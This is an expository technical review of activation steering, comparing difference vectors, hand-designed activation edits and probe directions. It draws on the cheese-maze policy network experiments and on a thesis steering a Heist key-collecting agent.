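# Steering vectors from paired inputs compared with hand-designed activation edits and learned probes

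## Three ways to change a network's activations

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a trained neural network's behaviour while it runs. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Steering keeps those weights and changes the network's activations, the intermediate results it computes along the way. The change lasts only as long as someone applies it, and it takes little computation. Researchers have tried steering on agents that walk through mazes, on image classifiers and image generators, and on language models, where the targets range from the topic of a text to the model's tendency to flatter the user.

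The hard part of changing a network's activations is deciding what change to make. One option is to run the network on two inputs that differ in a single respect and use the difference between their activations. A researcher can also study the network and choose which activations to set by hand, or train a classifier to recognise a property from the activations and then push them in the direction it has learned. Each method can produce a striking demonstration on a well-chosen example, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

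### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the resulting list to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The numbers a layer produces for an input x are its activations, written a(x). They vary with the input, while the weights used in the sums stay fixed.

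Networks that process images usually arrange their activations in grids. Each grid, or channel, holds the responses to one learned pattern, and each point in the grid corresponds to a place in the image. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that chooses a mouse's moves in a maze containing a piece of cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, for a total of 32,768.

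A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list of numbers for each token position. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, the residual stream. Because layers write by adding, a vector that an experimenter inserts stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) identifies this as the property that makes steering possible in transformers.

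Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis: one could rotate the whole space of activations and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the network's behaviour. A single number in the stream therefore need not mean anything on its own, and someone looking for numbers to edit by hand is more likely to find them in the channels of an image network.

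In a transformer, it is more natural to think in directions. Moving along a direction changes many activations together in fixed proportions. Most work on steering assumes that networks represent many concepts as directions, so that moving the activations along a concept's direction strengthens that concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and each successful or failed edit is a small test of it. Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

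### Difference vectors, hand-designed edits and probe directions

A matched pair consists of two inputs, x⁺ and x⁻, that are the same except for the one thing to be steered, such as a maze with its cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting the activations gives a difference vector,

v = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻),

and steering adds a multiple of it to the activations of some other forward pass:

a′ = a + αv.

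The coefficient α sets the strength of the edit. A positive value pushes towards the property of x⁺, and a negative value pushes away from it. With n pairs, the steering vector is the average of the n differences.

Vector arithmetic of this kind is older than its use on language models. Researchers had added "smile" vectors to the internal codes of image generators by 2016, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for a language model by running an optimisation for each one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dispensed with the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations of two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the scaled result at chosen token positions of another prompt. A single pair can be noisy, and later in the same year Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues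 (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs is one multiple-choice question that ends once with the answer letter showing the behaviour and once with the other letter, and they add the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt. (Many later papers cite this work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, the name on the conference version.)

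A hand-designed edit starts from a person's understanding of the network. The person picks certain activations and either overwrites each with a fixed value, a′ⱼ = c, which is called clamping, or shifts it, a′ⱼ = aⱼ + c. The other activations are not edited. Mini and colleagues clamped one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 and could partly redirect the mouse. To find activations worth editing, they used activation resampling, which replaces chosen activations with the values the network computes on a different input and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. A sparse autoencoder can also supply candidates. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active on any input. Training produces these directions, called features, but a person or a selection rule still has to pick the one to use.

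A probe is a classifier that reads a property from activations. The usual kind is linear. It computes a score w·a + b, where w·a multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The weight vector w then serves as a steering vector, the probe direction:

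a′ = a + αw.

A non-linear classifier has no single w. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) gives the general rule a′ = a − α∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the current activation, so the direction of the edit can differ for each input. With a linear probe, the gradient is always a multiple of w, and the rule reduces to the formula above. Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues, 2023) uses probes only to choose where to edit. They select a few attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions, and the direction of the shift at each head is a difference of means.

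An invented network with three activations in the edited layer shows how these methods differ. With the mouse at its starting square, the activations are (4, 1, 3) when the maze has cheese and (1, 1, 2) when the same maze has none, so the difference vector is (3, 0, 1). A researcher has noticed that the first activation is high whenever there is cheese. Someone else has trained a probe on many labelled mazes and obtained w = (2, 0, −1) and b = −2.5. The mouse has since moved to a square where the activations are (5, 2, 0), and the goal is to make the network ignore the cheese.

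| Edit | Calculation | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector, α = −1 | (5, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 1) | (2, 2, −1) |
| Hand-designed clamp | set the first activation to 1 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Hand-designed shift | subtract 3 from the first activation | (2, 2, 0) |
| Probe direction, α = −1.5 | (5, 2, 0) − 1.5 × (2, 0, −1) | (2, 2, 1.5) |

Every edit lowers the first activation, but the difference vector and the probe direction move the third in opposite directions. The difference vector lowers it to −1 because it was higher in the run with cheese. If this layer normally replaces negative values with zero, the later layers have never received a negative value from it. The probe direction raises the third activation, since a classifier can give a negative weight to an activation that only helps cancel noise in another. This edit works well by the probe's own measure, lowering the score from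 7.5 to 0, the probe's decision boundary, but the score doesn't show whether the mouse still heads for the cheese. The clamp sets the first activation to 1 at every square and erases anything else it encoded, while the shift preserves its variation from square to square.

### What matched pairs contribute

It is tempting to think that an averaged difference vector owes its quality to the pairwise subtraction. Simple algebra rules this out:

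(1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)] = (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ⁺) − (1/n) Σ a(xᵢ⁻).

For equally weighted matched pairs, the average difference between paired activations equals the difference between the two groups' average activations, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. Shuffling the partners at random would therefore give the same vector, so any benefit from using matched pairs comes from which inputs are in the two groups.

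Suppose the target is politeness, and suppose that long sentences add their own vector u to the activations. Long sentences make up 70% of the polite examples and 30% of the rude ones. The polite average then contains 0.7u and the rude average 0.3u, and the subtraction gives

v + 0.7u − 0.3u = v + 0.4u.

Steering with this vector makes the text more polite and also pushes it towards long sentences. In a matched pair, both members are long or both are short, so the polite and impolite groups have equal shares of long sentences and u, the sentence-length component, cancels. Two unpaired groups with equal shares of long sentences would also cancel u. The practical advantage of matching is that it balances every factor at once, including those that nobody thought to check.

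The cancellation is exact only if the factors' effects add up. If politeness has an extra effect z in long sentences, and 70% of the matched pairs are long, the average is v + 0.7z, which is partly specific to long sentences. Matching also cannot remove anything that changes together with the target within each pair. In the pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, one prompt always ends in A and the other in B, and they report that the activations always separate by letter. That difference cancels only if A marks the behaviour about as often as B does across the set.

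Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how an imbalance of topics in the training examples affects steering. For ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, they built one training set with the natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. They computed each steering vector as the mean activation for the concept minus the mean over all concepts. On the skewed set, this vector pointed mostly at the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to subtract the topic component, the score rose to 0.583. The topic component therefore caused the drop, and the skewed examples still held enough information about the concept. The skew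 was deliberately extreme, so the 46% drop is better read as a demonstration of the mechanism than as a typical loss.

The same fault can appear with images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age vector computed mostly from old men, which also changes apparent gender. True matched pairs are harder to obtain for images than for text. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 differ in style and stroke width as well as in value. It therefore matches each image in one group with an image in the other so that the total distance between their activations is as small as possible. By the identity above, if the matching uses every image once, it improves the individual differences but does not change their average.

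One vector is a fair summary of the set if each pair's difference points in nearly the same direction as the average. If the differences scatter, the average may describe hardly any of the pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by examining the spread of cosine similarities between each pair's difference and the average. Two unpaired groups don't allow this check because there are no differences from individual pairs to compare.

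Without matched inputs, researchers can subtract the average activations of failed runs from those of successful runs. The two groups in this outcome contrast may differ in more than their outcomes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested models on judging whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradiction items, success nearly always meant the output "contradiction" and failure the output "entailment", so the contrast could capture a preference for a label rather than reasoning skill. One remedy is to balance the successes and failures by class. Poupart and colleagues observe another problem: if two runs diverge at the same observation, a network without memory has identical activations at that moment, so the difference there is zero.

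### Why the source pair cannot test the vector

Subtracting a pair's vector from the very input it came from always appears to work. With α = −1,

a(x⁺) − [a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)] = a(x⁻).

In the invented example, (4, 1, 3) − (3, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 2), which is the activation for the maze without cheese. The later layers therefore receive the same input as they would if there were no cheese, and they compute the same output. This would be true of any network, even one with entangled internal representations, so the result is no evidence that the vector represents cheese. Resampling the whole layer from x⁻ would have the same effect.

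The argument holds only if the edit covers everything that passes from this layer to the later ones. In a transformer, subtracting a vector at the one token position it was taken from leaves the other positions unchanged, so the result may only partly match the counterfactual. A vector averaged over many pairs also does not reproduce any particular counterfactual.

Alex Turner, a co-author of the maze study, raised the objection himself in an online post about the experiments. He replied that the team computed the cheese vector with the mouse at its starting square and then subtracted it at all the other squares, where the identity no longer holds. The informative trials are therefore those on inputs that weren't used to compute the vector, such as other positions, mazes, or prompts.

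### Precision, side effects and transfer

Precision is how reliably an edit produces the intended change and not a similar one. For agents, researchers usually measure it as a probability. Mini and colleagues record how likely the mouse is to step towards the cheese at its decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. To test whether they can send the mouse to an arbitrary square, they take the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path, so that distant squares don't score lower just because the path has more steps. Poupart and colleagues use the probability that the agent takes the requested route out of two. For language models, Panickssery and colleagues report the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour on 50 held-out questions, and they have GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10.

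Ratings by a language model need some caution. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people score 296 steered and unsteered responses, and their scores ranked the five methods in the same order as the automated judge. Agreement on individual responses was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.55 for the presence of the concept and 0.19 for fluency, partly because the human raters gave most texts full marks for fluency. A score for the target attribute also does not measure changes to other attributes. An age edit that turns women into men may score well on an age classifier, and the fault can be detected only by measuring gender too.

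Side effects are unintended changes, including lost skill. In a gridworld with two routes to the goal, longer paths are a sign of damaged navigation. Turner and colleagues tested general knowledge and measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, on sentences unrelated to the steered topic. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Some benchmarks combine the target effect and side effects into one score. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Evaluations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, often multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that declines every question makes no false statements. Combined scores are useful for ranking methods, but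 they don't show which part failed.

An edit transfers if it works in settings other than the one it was made in, and those settings can differ a little or a lot. For the cheese vector, moving the mouse to another square is a small change, switching to another maze is a larger one, and switching to another network is larger still. Panickssery and colleagues build vectors from multiple-choice questions and test them on free-form answers. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extracts vectors from questions with and without an added instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", then tests them on new questions that contain no instruction. It also compares results on reasoning problems like those used to build the vector with results on problems from other sources.

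All these measures depend on the coefficient α. A small α may do nothing, while a large one can ruin the output. In one maze, Turner's vector for the top-right corner drove the mouse down and left when he added it at twenty times its normal size. The same α can also produce edits of different sizes in two methods, since a difference vector and a probe's weight vector can have very different lengths. Xenos and colleagues therefore express α as a fraction of the length of the activation being edited. On their emotion and personality tests, they report the strongest effect for which fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. In one of their comparisons, Poupart and colleagues scale each intervention so that it shifts the agent's action probabilities by the same overall amount. Without such a rule, a method can look more precise only because its user chose a larger α, or gentler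 only because its user chose a very small one.

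## A maze-solving agent steered by hand and by difference vectors

Mini and colleagues tried both hand-designed edits and difference vectors at the same layer of a maze-solving network. The network was one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralization, in which a network that did well in training competently pursues a different goal under new conditions.

### The network and its two destinations

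The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It takes a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and doing nothing. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, and walls pad the smaller ones to 25 × 25. No maze contains a loop, so exactly one shortest path connects any two squares. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner.

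Langosco and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Training ran for 200 million time steps over 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The fifteen networks differ in where the cheese could appear. For network n, it was always in the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with n = 5.

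When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner, and in a few mazes it stops short of both. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes with a decision square. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when it is close to the top-right corner or only a few steps from the decision square. The third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, matters even when the number of steps is the same. An efficient route planner would not use this distance, so the network seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks in the picture.

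### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Both kinds of edit act on the 128-channel layer halfway through the network, and the hand-designed edits started from the cheese vector, which was computed from a matched pair of inputs. According to Mini and colleagues' online post about the experiments, Peli Grietzer looked through the channels the vector affected and noticed channel 55, which has positive values (around 0.6) where the cheese is and negative values (around −0.2) elsewhere. When the cheese moves left, the positive patch moves left too. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, with no other visible effect. The team looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that follow the cheese in this way.

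A first test of what the eleven channels do was resampling, which replaces their values with those from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's location, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The gap is good evidence that the location matters. The new location may call for the same action as the old one, so the 40% is not a success rate. The 11% means that the channels also carry some other information.

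A second, broader test gave a weaker result. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares, then repeated the procedure with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

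The location of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but it adds just 0.38 percentage points to a change of 0.88% that occurs even when the location stays the same. That 0.88% is also larger than the change from the random channels. The team acknowledges that the results are weaker than its hypothesis predicts and suggests that it may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions. This could explain the size of the 0.88% but not why there is any change at all, because a channel that carried only the cheese's location would have the same values in both mazes, and replacing them would do nothing, however much the later layers relied on them. The team's other suggestion is more convincing. Most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide, so even a complete reversal at one fork barely changes the average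 over all squares. The decision-square test avoids this problem, but it has no random-channel control.

### Moving the target by hand

The team clamped a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times the usual value at the cheese. They settled on +5.5 after trying several values on one maze. To choose which activation to clamp, they scaled the target's position from the 25 × 25 maze grid to the 16 × 16 channel, so an activation does not correspond exactly to one square. In the successful examples, the mouse ignores the real cheese and walks to the target. In the failures, it usually heads for the top-right as before, and in some mazes its most probable path does not change.

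To measure this over many targets, Mini and colleagues used the geometric mean mentioned earlier, which they call the normalised path probability:

P(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t).

Here s₀ is the starting square, sₜ is the target, and t is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. Each factor π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network, with the edit in place, assigns to the correct step at square sᵢ. If every correct step has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 for a path of any length, although the chance of reaching the target without a wrong step falls from 59% for five steps to 0.5% for fifty.

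Because the score is averaged over steps, it can be high even when the mouse usually takes a wrong turn. Suppose a path has nine steps in corridors and one at a fork. The mouse takes the correct step with probability 0.95 in the corridors and 0.05 at the fork. The score is 0.71, even though the mouse takes the wrong turn at the fork 19 times out of 20. An average score of about 0.7 therefore does not mean that the mouse reaches 70% of its targets.

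Editing the single activation in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 on 13 × 13 mazes, with every accessible square serving as the target in turn. Clamping one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. For a ten-step path with exactly these scores, this would double the chance of walking straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Editing several channels also worked better than editing channel 55 with a larger value, so the improvement does not come only from a stronger edit. The network stores the cheese's location redundantly, and an edit to one channel conflicts with the others.

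Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms, which they did not find. They removed the cheese from the mazes before testing the edits, to reduce the variance, so only the individual examples, and not the averages, give evidence of how well an edited activation competes with real cheese elsewhere in the maze.

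Targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner are harder to reach. With an edit to the seven most effective channels, the average score falls from about 0.9 on that route to under 0.3 at a distance of 25 steps. Part of the decline occurs because the mouse rarely visits those squares even without the edit. Dividing the edited score by the unedited one corrects for this, and the ratio stays above 1, so the edit helps at every distance, though often not enough. One member of the team guessed, without calculating the rates, that in the largest mazes edits to about eleven activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

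Turner had the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes, but later measurements show the average score falling as mazes get larger. Both can be true because most squares in a small maze lie close to the mouse's usual route. Their scores are high without any edit, so an edit can raise them only slightly.

The team also tried setting all of channel 55 to −0.2, except for a high value at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well as the single clamp. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement erased the positive values there. Clamping channel 88 had much the same effect as clamping channel 55, while clamping channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. The later layers do not use the eleven similar-looking channels in the same way.

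### Removing the cheese and opening the corner

The team computed a cheese vector for each maze and subtracted it throughout that maze (α = −1). They tried this at every available layer and kept one where the effect looked interesting. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose, and the other actions hardly changed. The probability of going for the cheese noticeably increased in only one maze, by just 0.005. This is the study's strongest result, as the effect is large and consistent and the mouse keeps navigating instead of freezing or wandering.

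To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude. The mouse's movements became incoherent, which suggests that the direction of the vector matters. But this control may be harsh. Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring places, so at this depth the presence of cheese can alter at most a 10 × 10 block of each 16 × 16 channel. Random numbers spread over the entire grid would disturb many activations that the cheese vector does not change.

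Grietzer observed that the mouse is more attracted to the top-right when the maze has a path to the extreme corner of the grid. To make the top-right vector, Turner therefore paired each maze with a copy in which he had opened such a path, leaving the mouse and the cheese where they were. Adding the difference with α = 1 made the mouse more likely to head for the corner at the decision squares of the same 100 mazes. In some mazes where the mouse normally settles partway up the right-hand side, it continued to the top. In one maze, Turner found a minor effect at α = 0.5 and a strong one at α = 1, with little further change at 5 or 10.

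The published definitions of this vector conflict. In the main text of their paper, Mini and colleagues subtract the activations for the modified maze from those for the original, and their formula also removes the cheese from the modified maze. In an appendix, they subtract the original from the modified, as Turner's post does. Only the appendix version fits the results. An open path makes the corner more attractive, so a vector that draws the mouse there when added must include the open path with a positive sign. The main-text formula is probably a mistake, because adding its vector would subtract the open path and strengthen the signal for cheese.

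Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. The team had expected the two edits to interfere, but they did not, although the evidence consists of examples rather than a count over many mazes. The result is less surprising given that one vector is confined to the area around the cheese and the other to the area around the new path. If these areas are far apart, the two edits change different activations.

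### Why each vector works in only one direction

Adding the cheese vector does not make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector does not keep it away from the corner. "I wish I knew why," Turner writes. If the cheese vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, as the team first thought, adding it should have had an effect. Grietzer proposed that the vector acts on the network's perception of one place in the maze. On this account, subtracting the vector removes the signal that cheese is there, while adding it strengthens a signal that is already clear, which may not change the mouse's behavior.

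The same reasoning can be applied to the top-right vector. Turner tested it in mazes without a path to the extreme corner, where adding the vector supplies the missing path and subtracting it removes a path that is already absent. On this reading, an edit works when it moves the activations from the current maze towards those of the other maze in the pair. The opposite edit moves them towards a maze that matches neither of the pair, with cheese added a second time or an absent path removed. Subtracting the vector in a maze that already has a path to the corner would test this.

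Adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in at least one network, the one trained with cheese in the top-right 6 × 6 squares, though Turner describes this in only one maze. A ceiling effect may also contribute to the asymmetry, since a median probability of 0.81 leaves limited room for an increase.

If the cheese vector acts on perception, subtracting it should be equivalent to hiding the cheese. This is true by construction when the mouse is at the starting square, where the vector was computed. Because convolutions are local, the mouse's position affects the activations around the cheese only if the mouse is close enough. So when the cheese is far from both the starting square and the mouse's current square, subtracting the vector still gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. With blocks of 10 × 10, "far" means roughly fifteen maze squares horizontally or vertically,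 which is possible only in the larger mazes.

The examples in the paper partly fit this account. Subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese lead to the same behaviour in the 23 × 23 maze generated from seed 12 (the seed determines the layout). They lead to different behaviour in the maze from seed 7, which is only 5 × 5, so the mouse is never far from the cheese. But they also match in the maze from seed 0, which is mid-sized and where the mouse is often close enough to the cheese for the guarantee to fail. Mini and colleagues call hiding the cheese an important approximation to what the vector does and "not the whole story". Trials with the mouse close to the cheese are the most informative about the vector, because their outcome is not fixed in advance.

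### Where the vectors transfer

A cheese vector from one maze usually has no effect in another. The vector from seed 0 had no effect in seed 3, but it worked in seed 795, which has different walls but the cheese in the same position. Mini and colleagues found that a vector can often transfer when the cheese has moved by no more than two squares in each direction. They judged this from individual mazes and gave no success rate. The pattern suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular place, rather than cheese in general or the mouse's interest in it.

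The top-right vector transfers better to other mazes, perhaps because large mazes have their corners in about the same place. Turner used the vector from seed 0 successfully in seed 2. In seed 28, it made the mouse tend to go up and then right, but not quite reach the corner. A vector from seed 1, a 3 × 3 maze, made the mouse navigate competently to the middle of the larger maze in seed 60. Padding may explain this, since a 3 × 3 maze sits in the centre of the picture with walls all around it, and its top-right corner is therefore near the centre too. The vector apparently led the mouse to the same location in the picture, which was no longer a corner in the larger maze.

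Turner also repeated the cheese-vector procedure on the other networks from Langosco and colleagues. He predicted beforehand, with 80% confidence, that it would clearly work on at least seven of the fourteen. It worked on nearly all of them. The network with n = 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress, and the one with n = 2 does so too rarely to judge the effect clearly. The result for n = 14 was less clean, possibly because the coefficient was too large. Turner again judged the results by eye, and he computed a new vector for each network. The results show that the procedure transfers to networks with similar training, which is a weaker form of transfer than reusing one network's vector in another.

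### Two aims and two measures

The team used hand-designed edits and difference vectors for different purposes and scored them on different scales, so the study does not directly compare the two methods.

| Edit | Aim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation in channel 55 at +5.5 | Send the mouse to any chosen square | 13 × 13 mazes without cheese | Average path score of 0.647 |
| One activation in each of 11 channels at +1.0 | Send the mouse to any chosen square | 13 × 13 mazes without cheese | Average path score of 0.695 |
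| Cheese vector, α = −1 | Make the mouse ignore the cheese | Decision squares in 100 mazes | Median probability of the cheese action falls from 0.81 to 0.03 |
| Top-right vector, α = +1 | Draw the mouse to the corner | Decision squares in 100 mazes | Probability of the corner action rises |

The hand-designed edits had the harder task because they had to bring the mouse to squares it seldom visits, while both vectors push it towards the top-right, where it often goes anyway. A path score also covers every step to the target, whereas the decision-square probability covers only one step.

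The two methods come closest to sharing a task when they are used to suppress the mouse's interest in cheese. Setting channel 55 to zero had a subtle effect, while subtracting the cheese vector suppressed that interest almost completely. But the vector changes all the affected channels and the hand edit changes only one, and the team gives no figure for the hand edit. A fairer test would zero all eleven channels around the cheese and measure the result at the same decision squares.

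A difference vector could also be used for the harder task of steering the agent to a target square. One could subtract the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese on the target square, then add the resulting vector in the cheese-free maze. On the first step, the result would be identical to placing real cheese on the target square, which outperformed both hand-designed edits. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain on later steps.

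The study does not include a probe direction, although the cheese's location is easy to read from networks of this kind. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) describes linear probes for a related maze-solving network. Each probe detected whether cheese was at one particular square, using data from 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. At the outputs of the residual blocks, the kind of layer that Mini and colleagues edited, the probes' F1 scores (which penalise both missed cheese and false alarms) were between 99.88% and 100%. These scores show that the network holds information about the cheese's location, but not that adding a probe's weights to the activations would steer the mouse. A probe for one square would probably share the cheese vector's limit and be of little use when the cheese is elsewhere.

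### Whether channel 55 holds a goal or a belief

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as goal representations, and in the online post they treat channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the post objected that the channel might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes whenever the cheese moves, and moving the cheese should change that belief but not the goal.

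The team gave two replies. First, several channels encode the location of the cheese, and each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. In that sense, the channels gate different pieces of cheese-seeking behaviour. Second, the team used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. They argued that any such motivation must consist of simple operations that do not individually look like motivation, and that encoding the cheese's location can be one of them.

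The reader argued that the disagreement matters in practice because someone who controls an agent by giving it false beliefs has to predict how it will act on each one, which becomes harder as its plans become more complicated. Changing the agent's goals would avoid this problem. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not scale, but said it was mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured.

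The maze results fit the belief interpretation better for both channel 55 and the cheese vector. The vector stops working when the cheese is elsewhere, whereas a vector that removed the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The mouse also treats a clamped activation much as it treats real cheese, following it near the top-right and often ignoring it further away. In their appendix, the team says that subtracting the vector probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location. But with only one kind of object to collect in the maze, it is hard to tell a change of goal from a change of perceived location, which is one reason to look at a later agent with several targets.

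Another reader suggested finding where perception ends by subtracting the cheese at successive layers. Subtraction would trivially hide the cheese in the input picture, and it should also hide it at any layer that is still decoding the picture. The first layer where this stops working would then mark where the network starts computing its moves.

*Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, examines the last convolutional layer and finds channels closer to the choice of action. It again starts from a matched pair, two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differs greatly between them. Its total activation is high when the mouse should go up, and other channels correspond to other directions. When the cheese is in the training region, a high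 total almost always means that the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the path often leads another way despite a high total, yet the mouse still goes up in about 95% of the cases examined.

The study then used this finding to design an edit by hand. It set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where a signal to go up is usually harmful. The share of full episodes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. The edit makes the mouse better at reaching the cheese without changing where the cheese appears to be, so it acts on something other than the belief in channel 55. But channel 121 is not a clean example of a goal either, because it stands for a direction of movement and would be useful in mazes where the cheese is above the mouse. Even in the mazes chosen for this test, the edit sometimes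 did harm, and in 3.5% of them the mouse found the cheese only without the edit.

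## A key-collecting agent redirected by one added number

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town extended the cheese-maze experiments to a game with four objects to collect, where a change of target is easier to recognise. The most effective edit for choosing a new target was to add the same number to every activation in a layer.

### The game and the network

The agent plays Heist, a game from Procgen, the same collection as the cheese maze. It has to reach a yellow gem behind up to three layers of coloured locks, and each lock can open only after the previous one (*EnvGen*, 2024). The key order is always blue, green, red.

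The network has five convolutional layers, compared with fifteen in the maze network. It follows a design that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Understanding RL Vision* to make an agent for another game, CoinRun, easier to interpret. In that design, the first convolutional layer has 16 channels and the other four have 32 each. The researcher trained the network with proximal policy optimisation for about 800 million steps, using newly generated levels throughout because a network this small did not learn the game from a few hundred fixed ones.

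For the main steering tests, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. The objects changed arms between trials, so the agent preferred the key rather than a particular direction.

### The same channels for every target

To find out how the network represents its target, the researcher recorded the agent's walk through a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step, the network received four versions of the picture, identical except for the object, which was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. The researcher then averaged each channel's activations over all positions. The same channels were active in all four versions, at a different level for each object.

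During the walk, the four averages also rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third layer analyzed, conv3a, and 0.931 in the fourth, conv4a. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared code than they appear, because the four pictures have the same walls and agent position, which could make the averages move together regardless of how the network processed the object. The constant gaps between the averages are more informative, but they could reflect the object's appearance rather than its role, since the only object in the maze is also the current target.

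Over full episodes, the average activation in the channels that vary most jumps whenever the agent collects something. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rises from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. This is some evidence for the researcher's conclusion that the activation level indicates which target is current.

### Adding a constant to a whole layer

If the level marks the target, changing the level should change the target. To test this, the researcher added a constant c to every activation in a layer, tried a range of values for c in each layer, and recorded which object the agent collected.

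| Layer | Offset c | Result in the cross maze |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem, 50% |

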